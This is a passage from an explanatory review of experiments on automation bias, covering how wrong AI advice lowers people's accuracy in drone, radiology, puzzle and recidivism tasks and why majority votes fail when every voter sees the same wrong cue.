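These percentages include people who would have chosen the same medicine without the AI, so they don't measure how often people followed its advice. In about half of the cases, the medicine was second-best but would still work, and accepting it to save time may be reasonable. The AI was more useful under time pressure. The timers reduced accuracy from 66% to 51% among people working alone, but only from 77% to 74% among those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle.

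The effect was not consistent across the other groups. Among people who answered first and then saw the recommendation, agreement with the AI in these cases rose from 36% to 44%, a much less certain increase. In a group that received help in varying forms, it fell from 50% to 44%. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers. Agreement was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could have been due to chance. People tended to keep working quickly after a timed period ended, which may have hidden part of the effect.

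The face-matching experiment varied both time pressure and whether the advice was correct. Participants judged 78 pairs of faces alone, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and on 14.8% after a ten-second view. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference arose because people made more mistakes after a short view, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right.

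When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 31.1% of its initial level after a ten-second view and by 44.4% after a two-second view. These figures are close to the rates at which people followed wrong advice, if few people abandoned a wrong answer that the system had just supported. The increase with the shorter view was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed a similar pattern, also without significant effects.

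Older studies disagree too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation under time pressure. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. The same increase in compliance would be harmful with an unreliable aid.

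Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit. Their participants inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each. Time pressure did not improve overall performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Rosbach and her co-authors cite this study as an example of lower reliance in time-critical situations, so the timing of the advice may explain some of the disagreement between experiments.

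Researchers also mean different things by "reliance", which can refer to asking for help more often or to accepting wrong help. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people called on the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Together, these experiments suggest that time pressure often increases the influence of advice, especially when people see it before judging for themselves. They do not establish how much more often people abandon a correct judgement because of time pressure.

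### Competing tasks and interruptions

Lyell and colleagues point out that some people show automation bias while doing a single task, although the prevailing view among researchers who study pilots and control-room operators is that it occurs only when people have several tasks at once. They suggest that the bias may depend on how complicated it is to verify the automation, and that the demands of simultaneous tasks add up.

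Their prescribing experiment tested part of this idea. Simple scenarios contained six pieces of relevant information and asked for three drugs, while complex ones contained 17 pieces and asked for eight. In some simple scenarios, students were interrupted while reading about a drug and had to finish a dose calculation before continuing. When the alert system failed to flag a harmful drug, students prescribed it in 79.2% of uninterrupted simple scenarios, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75.0% of complex ones. False alerts led them to leave out a safe drug in 69.2% of uninterrupted simple scenarios, 59.5% of interrupted ones and 64.2% of complex ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

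This is evidence against a large effect of interruptions, but perhaps not against a large effect of workload in general. Without alerts, the students let the harmful drug through in 45.8% of simple scenarios, 54.8% of interrupted ones and 48.3% of complex ones, and those differences could also have been due to chance. The interruptions and the extra information may have been too mild to strain the students' attention.

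Studies disagree on whether people trust and rely on automation more when their workload is higher. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), cite a 2004 experiment by Biros and others in which people relied more on automation under a higher workload. Their own study asked 126 students to choose a route for a military convoy when an automated map recommended one road and an intelligence officer another. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, but workload did not significantly affect which source they followed.

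That result is weak evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers measured workload afterwards instead of varying it. Students may have found the choice harder because they distrusted the map. Their answers to the different workload questions were also only weakly related, which makes the overall rating hard to interpret. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people may lack the attention to assess whether an automated tool deserves trust, and may therefore trust it less. The usual argument is that the same lack of attention makes people trust the tool more.

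### Why the drone experiments cannot settle the question

When the AI is wrong, people can be less accurate under high workload even if they follow wrong advice no more often. Suppose drone operators start with the accuracy that Baker and colleagues measured without advice, and a wrong cue makes them abandon 20% of their correct judgements in both daylight and dim light. If they never correct a mistake that the cue supports, they will be right 75% of the time in daylight and 62% in dim light when the cue is wrong (own calculation). The gap arises entirely because fewer of their initial judgements are correct in dim light.

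To find out whether workload makes wrong advice more harmful, researchers need to compare the damage at both levels:

extra harm under high workload = (U<sub>high</sub> − W<sub>high</sub>) − (U<sub>low</sub> − W<sub>low</sub>)

Here U is accuracy without advice and W is accuracy when the AI is wrong. In the example, the wrong cue lowers operators' accuracy by about 16 percentage points in dim light and 19 in daylight, so the extra harm is about −3 points. Wrong advice does slightly less damage in dim light because there are fewer correct judgements for it to overturn. If dim light also made operators more willing to follow the cue, raising the follow rate there to 30%, the cue would lower their accuracy by about 23 points and the extra harm would be about 4 points (own calculation).

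The 2026 experiment gives U for both kinds of light, but the 2025 drone paper reports results with a wrong cue only under high workload. Without matching results in daylight, the drone paper cannot show that workload made the wrong cue more harmful.

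## How far one person's accuracy falls when the advice is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared people who could receive wrong advice with people who worked alone, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

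In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult the language model GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone.

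The loss was probably larger among people who read the wrong advice, because people opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles. If those who left it closed did as well as the group without AI, those who consulted a wrong AI solved only about 19% (own calculation). This estimate is rough because people may have asked for help mainly with puzzles they found hard.

When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But some of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the AI, so 79.8% overstates how often people followed wrong advice. Others may have thought about the AI's explanation and found it convincing. Trusting the AI was not foolish either, because access to it raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51% (own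 calculation), even though it was wrong about half the time.

A second experiment by Shaw and Nave makes a comparison that the drone studies lack, though for a different kind of workload. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. In an analysis that combined their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without AI and by 11.3 points with a wrong AI, so it did about 2 points less harm when the AI was wrong (own calculation). Hurried people did worse with wrong advice mainly because they did worse in general. They were no more likely to follow it, giving the AI's wrong answer in 72.3% of the cases in which they consulted it, compared with 74.6% without a time limit.

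### Faces, X-rays and hospital patients

Accuracy fell somewhat less in a perceptual task. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, that was wrong half the time. Participants judged about 76% of faces correctly when the prediction was right and 57% when it was wrong (own calculation). The paper gives 67% as the accuracy of people without guidance, a figure from an earlier study, which implies a loss of about 10 points. Another figure in the paper puts unaided accuracy on the selected faces at about 71%, so the loss may have been nearer 14 points.

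Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* by asking for answers before and after the advice. They had 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers look for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first answered alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then saw its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was a real system that had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study.

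When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points for students and 15 for radiographers. The gains are better established than the losses, which rest on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Each participant saw only three examinations. Participants gave their first answers for each image but their final answers for the whole examination, so some of the change may not have come from the AI.

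A much larger experiment suggests that misleading predictions can do more damage than this. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested tools that help nurses recognise patients about to need emergency care. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients.

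*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in people's concern relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI, not percentage points of accuracy. Suppose that average concern without AI is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 100% loss is then a three-point shift in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look like an ordinary case.

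Those figures describe the extremes, so the average wrong prediction presumably did less harm. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is mainly evidence about students. Still, some of the misleading predictions were for cases that participants handled easily without AI. The patient's vital signs and laboratory results were on the screen throughout. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

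### When the only comparison is with correct advice

Some of the largest reported losses in accuracy come from comparing wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

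The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for those with moderate experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

These gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. In the first puzzle experiment, the gap was almost 40 points, although wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 14 points from the unaided level. The radiologists' gap cannot be divided this way without knowing how they would have rated the mammograms alone. Still, an accuracy of 19.8% is so low that most of these radiologists must have been capable of better, unless the mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard.

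| Task | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | No advice | 45.8% | 31.5% | 14 |
| Real or computer-generated faces | No advice | 67% | 57% | 10 |
| X-rays, students | No advice | 59.0% | 49.4% | 10 |
| X-rays, qualified radiographers | No advice | 68.6% | 64.3% | 4 |
| Mammograms, least experienced | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
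| Mammograms, most experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

Another experiment that Sánchez reviews shows that people can also do much worse with wrong AI advice than they would unaided. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they used the AI. These were omission errors, since the AI gave no prompt for these cancers rather than labelling them harmless. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

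Language models can mislead doctors even when the doctors decide for themselves whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this. Sánchez reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and that one group received ordinary model advice while the other received advice with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The baseline was again better advice. Because there was no untrained group, the trial shows that the course did not prevent the harm, but not whether it reduced it.

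### Poor discrimination and a general readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates poor discrimination between right and wrong advice from a general readiness to accept advice. It assumes that a person forms an impression of how likely each recommendation is to be right and accepts those that seem likely enough.

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if the person cannot tell them apart at all. Response bias, written c, describes how strong an impression the person requires. A negative value means a general readiness to accept advice, and a positive value a general readiness to reject it. Both come from two acceptance rates:

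d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose an AI adviser gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, in a task with two possible answers. Anyone who rejects a recommendation gives the other answer. The table shows what happens if a person with a d′ of 1 becomes either more suspicious or better at telling good advice from bad (own calculation).

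| | Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (d′ = 1, c = −0.78) | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| More suspicious (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 55 | 14 | 69 |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 2, c = −0.28) | 72 | 15 | 87 |

A person who only becomes more suspicious of the advice makes six fewer mistakes when it is wrong, but also rejects 17 more correct recommendations. Getting better at telling right advice from wrong prevents seven mistakes without those extra rejections.

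For the face experiment, Pearson, Dror and colleagues report a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, which they interpret as an ability to tell real faces from computer-generated ones and a tendency to answer "real". But they counted a correct answer with correct guidance as a hit and an incorrect answer with wrong guidance as a false alarm. By these definitions, the numbers measure how people responded to good and bad guidance, and the negative c is a tendency to agree with the guidance.

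Participants agreed, on average, with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson, Dror and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But someone who never looked at the guidance would produce a similar pattern by being right about most faces. At 67% accuracy, that person would agree with about 27 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones, which gives a discrimination score (d′) of 0.88 and a response bias (c) of 0 (own calculation). The guidance seems to have made people agree more often with both correct and wrong predictions, without helping them tell the two apart. This would explain why their overall accuracy, 66%, was no better than the unaided figure.

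People can get better at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. In a third puzzle experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. With this pay and feedback, people who consulted the AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers (from 80.0% to 57.7%) and more of its correct ones (from 87.6% to 92.2%). This raises d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, from about 0.3 to 1.2 (own calculation). Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong and from 68.5% to 81.0% when it was right.

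Payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles without AI, raising their accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. The loss to wrong advice, relative to this unaided accuracy, therefore grew from about 12 to 19 percentage points (own calculation). People made fewer mistakes with a wrong AI than before, but they would have made fewer still without it. Accuracy when the AI is wrong measures how safe the decisions are, while the loss measures how much of the remaining error comes from the advice.

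### Why the losses differ so much

The experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them. Whether people could have solved the case alone probably matters. In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. But more competent people also make more correct judgements that misleading advice could overturn, and the nursing experiment shows that this can happen even in easy cases.

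Knowing how to solve a case may not help if checking the advice takes as much work as starting again. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can easily check an AI that marks a suspicious spot by looking at the spot, but that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify. The difficulty of checking might help explain the large gap in the mammography experiment, where the supposed AI gave a category for the whole examination.

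It might also explain why people fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

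Expertise generally reduces the harm. Among the X-ray readers, students reported that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of their responses, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

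That result comes from only a few readers, so it is weak evidence of complete protection. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still did far worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Morey and colleagues warn that across their experiments, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would recover from an AI's mistakes. Expertise probably helps most when it lets people see that a particular recommendation is wrong.

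How people come to trust an adviser may also matter. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the adviser a good record before it misled people. Every group saw these suggestions, so their effect is unknown. The X-ray readers had no such introduction to their AI, and their average trust fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale during the study, even though nobody told them the right answers. In the first puzzle experiment, people who already trusted AI more consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

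Calling the adviser an AI seems to matter less. For the faces in the experiment by Pearson, Dror and colleagues, results were similar whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

### Laboratory errors and real ones

These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because their advisers are wrong far more often than systems in actual use. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment and about half the time in the face and puzzle experiments. Sánchez points out that the mammography figures cannot be used to estimate the harm in routine screening, because the error rate was so high and the readings had no consequences for patients.

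The total harm from wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points, an AI that is wrong half the time causes about seven extra mistakes per 100 decisions, while one that is wrong 2% of the time causes about 0.3 (own calculation). Correct advice can outweigh this harm. With the gains and losses in the first puzzle experiment, an AI would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time (own calculation). AI support can also help in practice. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no increase in false alarms.

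But a high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate how much accuracy falls with each wrong recommendation. Frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, as the X-ray readers seem to have been, and the review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with constantly accurate systems. The laboratory figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of a single mistake on people's decisions.

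Systems in use are not always accurate either. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they could not easily have noticed these error rates.

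Laboratory tasks also differ from practice because they usually require an answer, whereas a doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. That option protects patients only if doctors recognise their uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

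## Why a majority vote can fail when everyone sees the same wrong advice

Organisations often guard against one person's mistakes by asking several people and going with the majority. This works well when people make different mistakes. But if they have all seen the same wrong advice, many of them may make the same mistake on the same case. This is a shared error, and adding more people who have seen the advice may not correct it.

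### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 50%, and that members' errors are independent, so one member's error on a case doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%.

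For three members who are each right with probability q, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

accuracy of a majority of three = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If each member is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three members, 73% with nine and about 98% with 101 (own calculation). When members are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the vote less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time with three members and 27% with nine.

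Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem and its successors are central to the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions. The usual objection is that voters influence each other, so their judgements are not independent. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* adds that independence can fail even among people who never interact, because their judgements have a common cause. Its example is the economic advisers of 2007, who shared theories about the economy and had seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

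An AI adviser can be a shared cause of error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single source. Doctors in different hospitals who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistake if they use the same AI system.

### How a wrong cue can turn the vote

Suppose a person would be right with probability p without advice, and abandons a correct judgement for a wrong cue with probability f, the follow rate for wrong advice. If nobody corrects a mistake that the cue supports, then:

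accuracy when the AI is wrong = (1 − f) × p

When the advice is wrong, a person's chance of being right is p(1 − f), where p is their accuracy alone and f is the rate at which they follow wrong advice. This chance falls below one half when f is greater than 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is about 36% for someone who is right 78% of the time alone, like the average drone operator in dim light, and about 47% for someone who is right 94% of the time, like the average operator in daylight (own calculation).

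When individual accuracy is close to 50%, a modest change in how often people follow wrong advice can greatly change the team's accuracy. Take nine people who would each be right 78% of the time without advice. If they follow a wrong cue 20% of the time, each person is right 62% of the time and their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they follow it 40% of the time, those figures fall to 47% and 42% (own calculation). This is a drop of 16 percentage points for each person and 36 for the team.

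These nine people still judge independently of one another after seeing the cue. When the cue is wrong, the competence premise fails because each person is now more likely to be wrong than right. Across all cases, the competence premise may hold, but the independence premise fails because people's mistakes are concentrated on the cases with a wrong cue.

### The 2025 drone experiment

Baker and colleagues tested majority votes under these conditions with 17 operators who worked alone and whose average age was 24. The operators wore virtual-reality headsets that simulated drone flight 25 metres above the ground, but they did not steer the drone. Objects came into view every 300 metres, at varying positions and angles. A marker over each object was red if the AI had classified it as a target and blue if it had not.

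Operators pressed a joystick button to answer "target" or "non-target". After two seconds the marker turned white as a warning, and half a second later it disappeared. Any answer after that counted as a miss. Operators then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Throughout, they wore an EEG cap that recorded electrical activity at the scalp.

Each person completed six blocks of 50 objects, alternating between midday light and the dimmer, high-workload scene. Everyone had the blocks in the same order, so the researchers could combine different people's answers to the same object. They formed every possible team of two, four, six and eight from the 17 operators and worked out how each team would have voted on each object.

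In dim light, operators averaged 43.5% correct on trials with a wrong cue. Two-person majority votes were right on 46.5% of these trials and eight-person votes on 42.6%. When the cue was correct, accuracy rose with team size, from 91.7% to 99.0%. Adding members therefore raised overall accuracy but slightly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Accuracy varied widely between people. On average, the best operator in each eight-person team was right on 82.6% of the wrong-cue trials. A typical team therefore had at least one member who could usually answer correctly despite the cue, but an equal vote let the others overrule that person. The researchers identified the best operators from their results, which a real team could not do in advance. Two other ways of combining the members' data, based on their confidence and their brain signals, did better than the equal vote when the cue was wrong.

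### Did shared errors push the teams below chance?

Baker and colleagues attribute the teams' failure to correlated errors, which they say can reverse the wisdom of the crowd. But in cases where individuals are right less than half the time, correlated answers tend to make a majority vote more accurate than independent answers would. If all eight members always gave the same answer, the team would be right as often as one member, 43.5% of the time. Eight independent voters with that accuracy would be right only about 36% of the time, with ties broken at random (own calculation). The actual teams were closer to the individual level. They fell below chance because most individual answers were wrong, which voting could not correct.

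It is unclear how strongly errors were correlated on these trials because the published figures are inconsistent. When ties are broken at random, a pair's vote is as accurate as the average of its two members. The pairs should have matched the individual average of 43.5%, but they scored 46.5%, probably because the researchers weighted people or trials differently when calculating the two figures. The table below uses the pairs' accuracy as the individual accuracy and compares the eight-person teams with eight independent voters (own calculation).

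| Dim light | Two-person teams | Eight-person teams | Eight independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Cue wrong | 46.5% | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| All trials | 84.5% | 89.4% | 98.6% |

By this calculation, the teams did almost exactly as well as independent voters on the wrong-cue trials (middle row). But if mistakes had been spread independently over all trials, eight-person teams would have been right 98.6% of the time (bottom row), about nine percentage points above their actual accuracy.

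Most of that gap comes from mixing trials with a wrong cue and trials without one. If team members voted independently within each kind of trial, and about 17% of trials had a wrong cue, the team would score about 90% overall (own calculation). The cue is the obvious reason the two kinds differed so much, although the objects with wrong cues may also have been harder to recognise.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra voters:

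effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among a thousand voters varies from case to case as much as it would among about ten independent voters. The two kinds of drone trial alone imply a correlation of about 0.2, so eight operators were equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more operators could not raise that number above about five (own calculation).

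Very large teams might do worse than teams of eight. If every operator had a 46.5% chance of being right after a wrong cue, a very large team would be wrong on almost all of those trials and right on almost all the others. It would score about 83% overall, the same as a person who always followed the cue (own calculation). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised jury theorem with more realistic premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. This simple model of the drone task is an exception, because a wrong cue leaves voters slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

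People also share errors without an AI, because some cases mislead almost everyone. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured this in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. People who never had AI help diagnosed 77.8% of the final 15 cases correctly. Their committees got 82.1% right, but would have reached 87.4% if members' errors had been independent. Another group had AI help with only the first 15 cases. On the last 15, its members got 87.7% right alone and 93.2% in committees, only 2.6 points below the figure for independent errors. AI help can evidently make people's mistakes more varied, at least after it is removed. Members of a third group, who had AI help during training, also did better alone than people without AI, but their committees were 5.8 points below the figure for independent errors.

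### Millions of votes from 17 people

The drone study has far less evidence behind it than its more than 11.7 million simulated team decisions suggest, because those decisions recombine the same people's answers about the same objects. Most of the decisions came from the 24,310 possible teams of eight. Each operator belonged to almost half of those teams, and two teams shared nearly four members on average. Only about 25 of the 150 objects in dim light had a wrong cue (own calculation).

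If each object tended to fool either nearly all the teams or none of them, the margin of error would be close to that for 25 coin tosses, about 19 percentage points either way (own calculation). Repeating the experiment with new objects could easily put eight-person teams above 50%. The four-point decline from teams of two to teams of eight is even less certain. The experiment does establish that voting gave these teams no substantial protection on the trials where the cue was wrong.

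The operators also never met, discussed an object or knew how anyone else had answered. Baker and colleagues argue that this resembles remote operations, in which operators contribute to a joint result without contact. The comparison is reasonable for a system that collects separate votes, but people who know that a colleague is checking the same thing may feel less need to check it themselves, or they may catch each other's mistakes.

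### Crews and double checks

In a second experiment on the simulated flight task, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the map and gauges while working through multiplication problems. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 1.85 events independently, both would miss only about 0.6 of the six (own calculation). The crews missed far more than that. The co-pilots' arithmetic may have been part of the reason, since it took attention away from the instruments.

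*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) later summarised the result as showing that crews and single decision makers were equally subject to automation bias. That is a little too strong, because finding no significant difference does not prove the two were equal. The participants were also students. A parallel NASA study used real pilots, but only in crews of two, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped.

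A second pilot seems to help when the aircraft malfunctions. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, in simulated flights with problems such as a fuel leak or unreliable airspeed readings, two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately than pilots flying alone and kept to the flight path better. However, the two pilots had separate jobs, one flying and one monitoring, and the tests did not measure how crews treat wrong advice.

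Social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they share it, could explain why some crews do no better than individuals. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people checked the automated decisions of a simulated chemical plant. Each person checked fewer decisions when working in a pair, and in one experiment two people together did not check significantly more than one person alone.

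Cymek's own experiments show that double checking can still work well. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modelled on breast screening. In the first experiment, two people inspected the same images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. At that solo rate, two people searching independently would together have found about 64% (own calculation), so there was no sign of loafing.

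In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were scripted. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the task. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. In the last quarter, the marks stopped, although nine targets remained. Second inspectors found 3.05 of them, close to the 3.21 that solo inspectors found, so relying on a good partner earlier did not leave them much worse than someone working alone.

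In these pairs, a target counted as found if either inspector marked it, so one person could make up for the other's miss. Majority voters lack this advantage, because one correct member is outvoted by several who have been misled. The drawback for pairs was more false alarms. In the first experiment, they made 3.0 over the whole task, compared with 1.6 for people alone.

### Groups that discuss the advice

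Discussion could help that one member by letting them explain why the AI is wrong. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023) by asking people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The advice came from COMPAS, a commercial system that several American states have used. After practice cases that showed how reliable the system was, 93 people judged six defendants alone. Another 233 people worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to agree on each answer in a chatroom.

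Groups gave the same answer as the AI more often than individuals did, whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was wrong, groups agreed 68% of the time and individuals 53%. The table converts these rates into accuracy and adds the expected accuracy of a majority vote among three independent people, each as accurate as the individuals (own calculation).

| | Individuals | Majority of three independent individuals | Groups after discussion |
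|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| AI wrong | 47% | 46% | 32% |

When the AI was wrong, a simple vote would have left accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy fell 15 points after discussion. Discussion seems to have made people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The discrimination score, d′, was about 0.25 for both individuals and groups (own calculation). Overall accuracy was 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

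Judging by the chat logs, the AI seems to have gained this influence through how groups used its prediction. Some opened their discussion with it, and members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle disagreements, and one participant wrote "let's just go with the machine". The study's design may have encouraged this, because a bot posted the AI's prediction as the first message in every chat and the groups could not move on until they agreed. Groups whose members weighed a defendant's race and charges differently relied less on the AI, but they were no more accurate.

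Discussion worked better in a small experiment with logic puzzles. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 students working alone with a handful of four-person groups. A simulated chatbot gave an answer and a reason for each of 19 puzzles. It was right about the first nine, to build trust, and wrong about six of the remaining ten. Individuals' final answers were right 69% of the time, about as often as the chatbot's. Groups that saw the advice before their discussion reached 79%, and those that discussed the puzzle first reached 75%. Groups also abandoned correct answers after wrong advice less often than individuals did.

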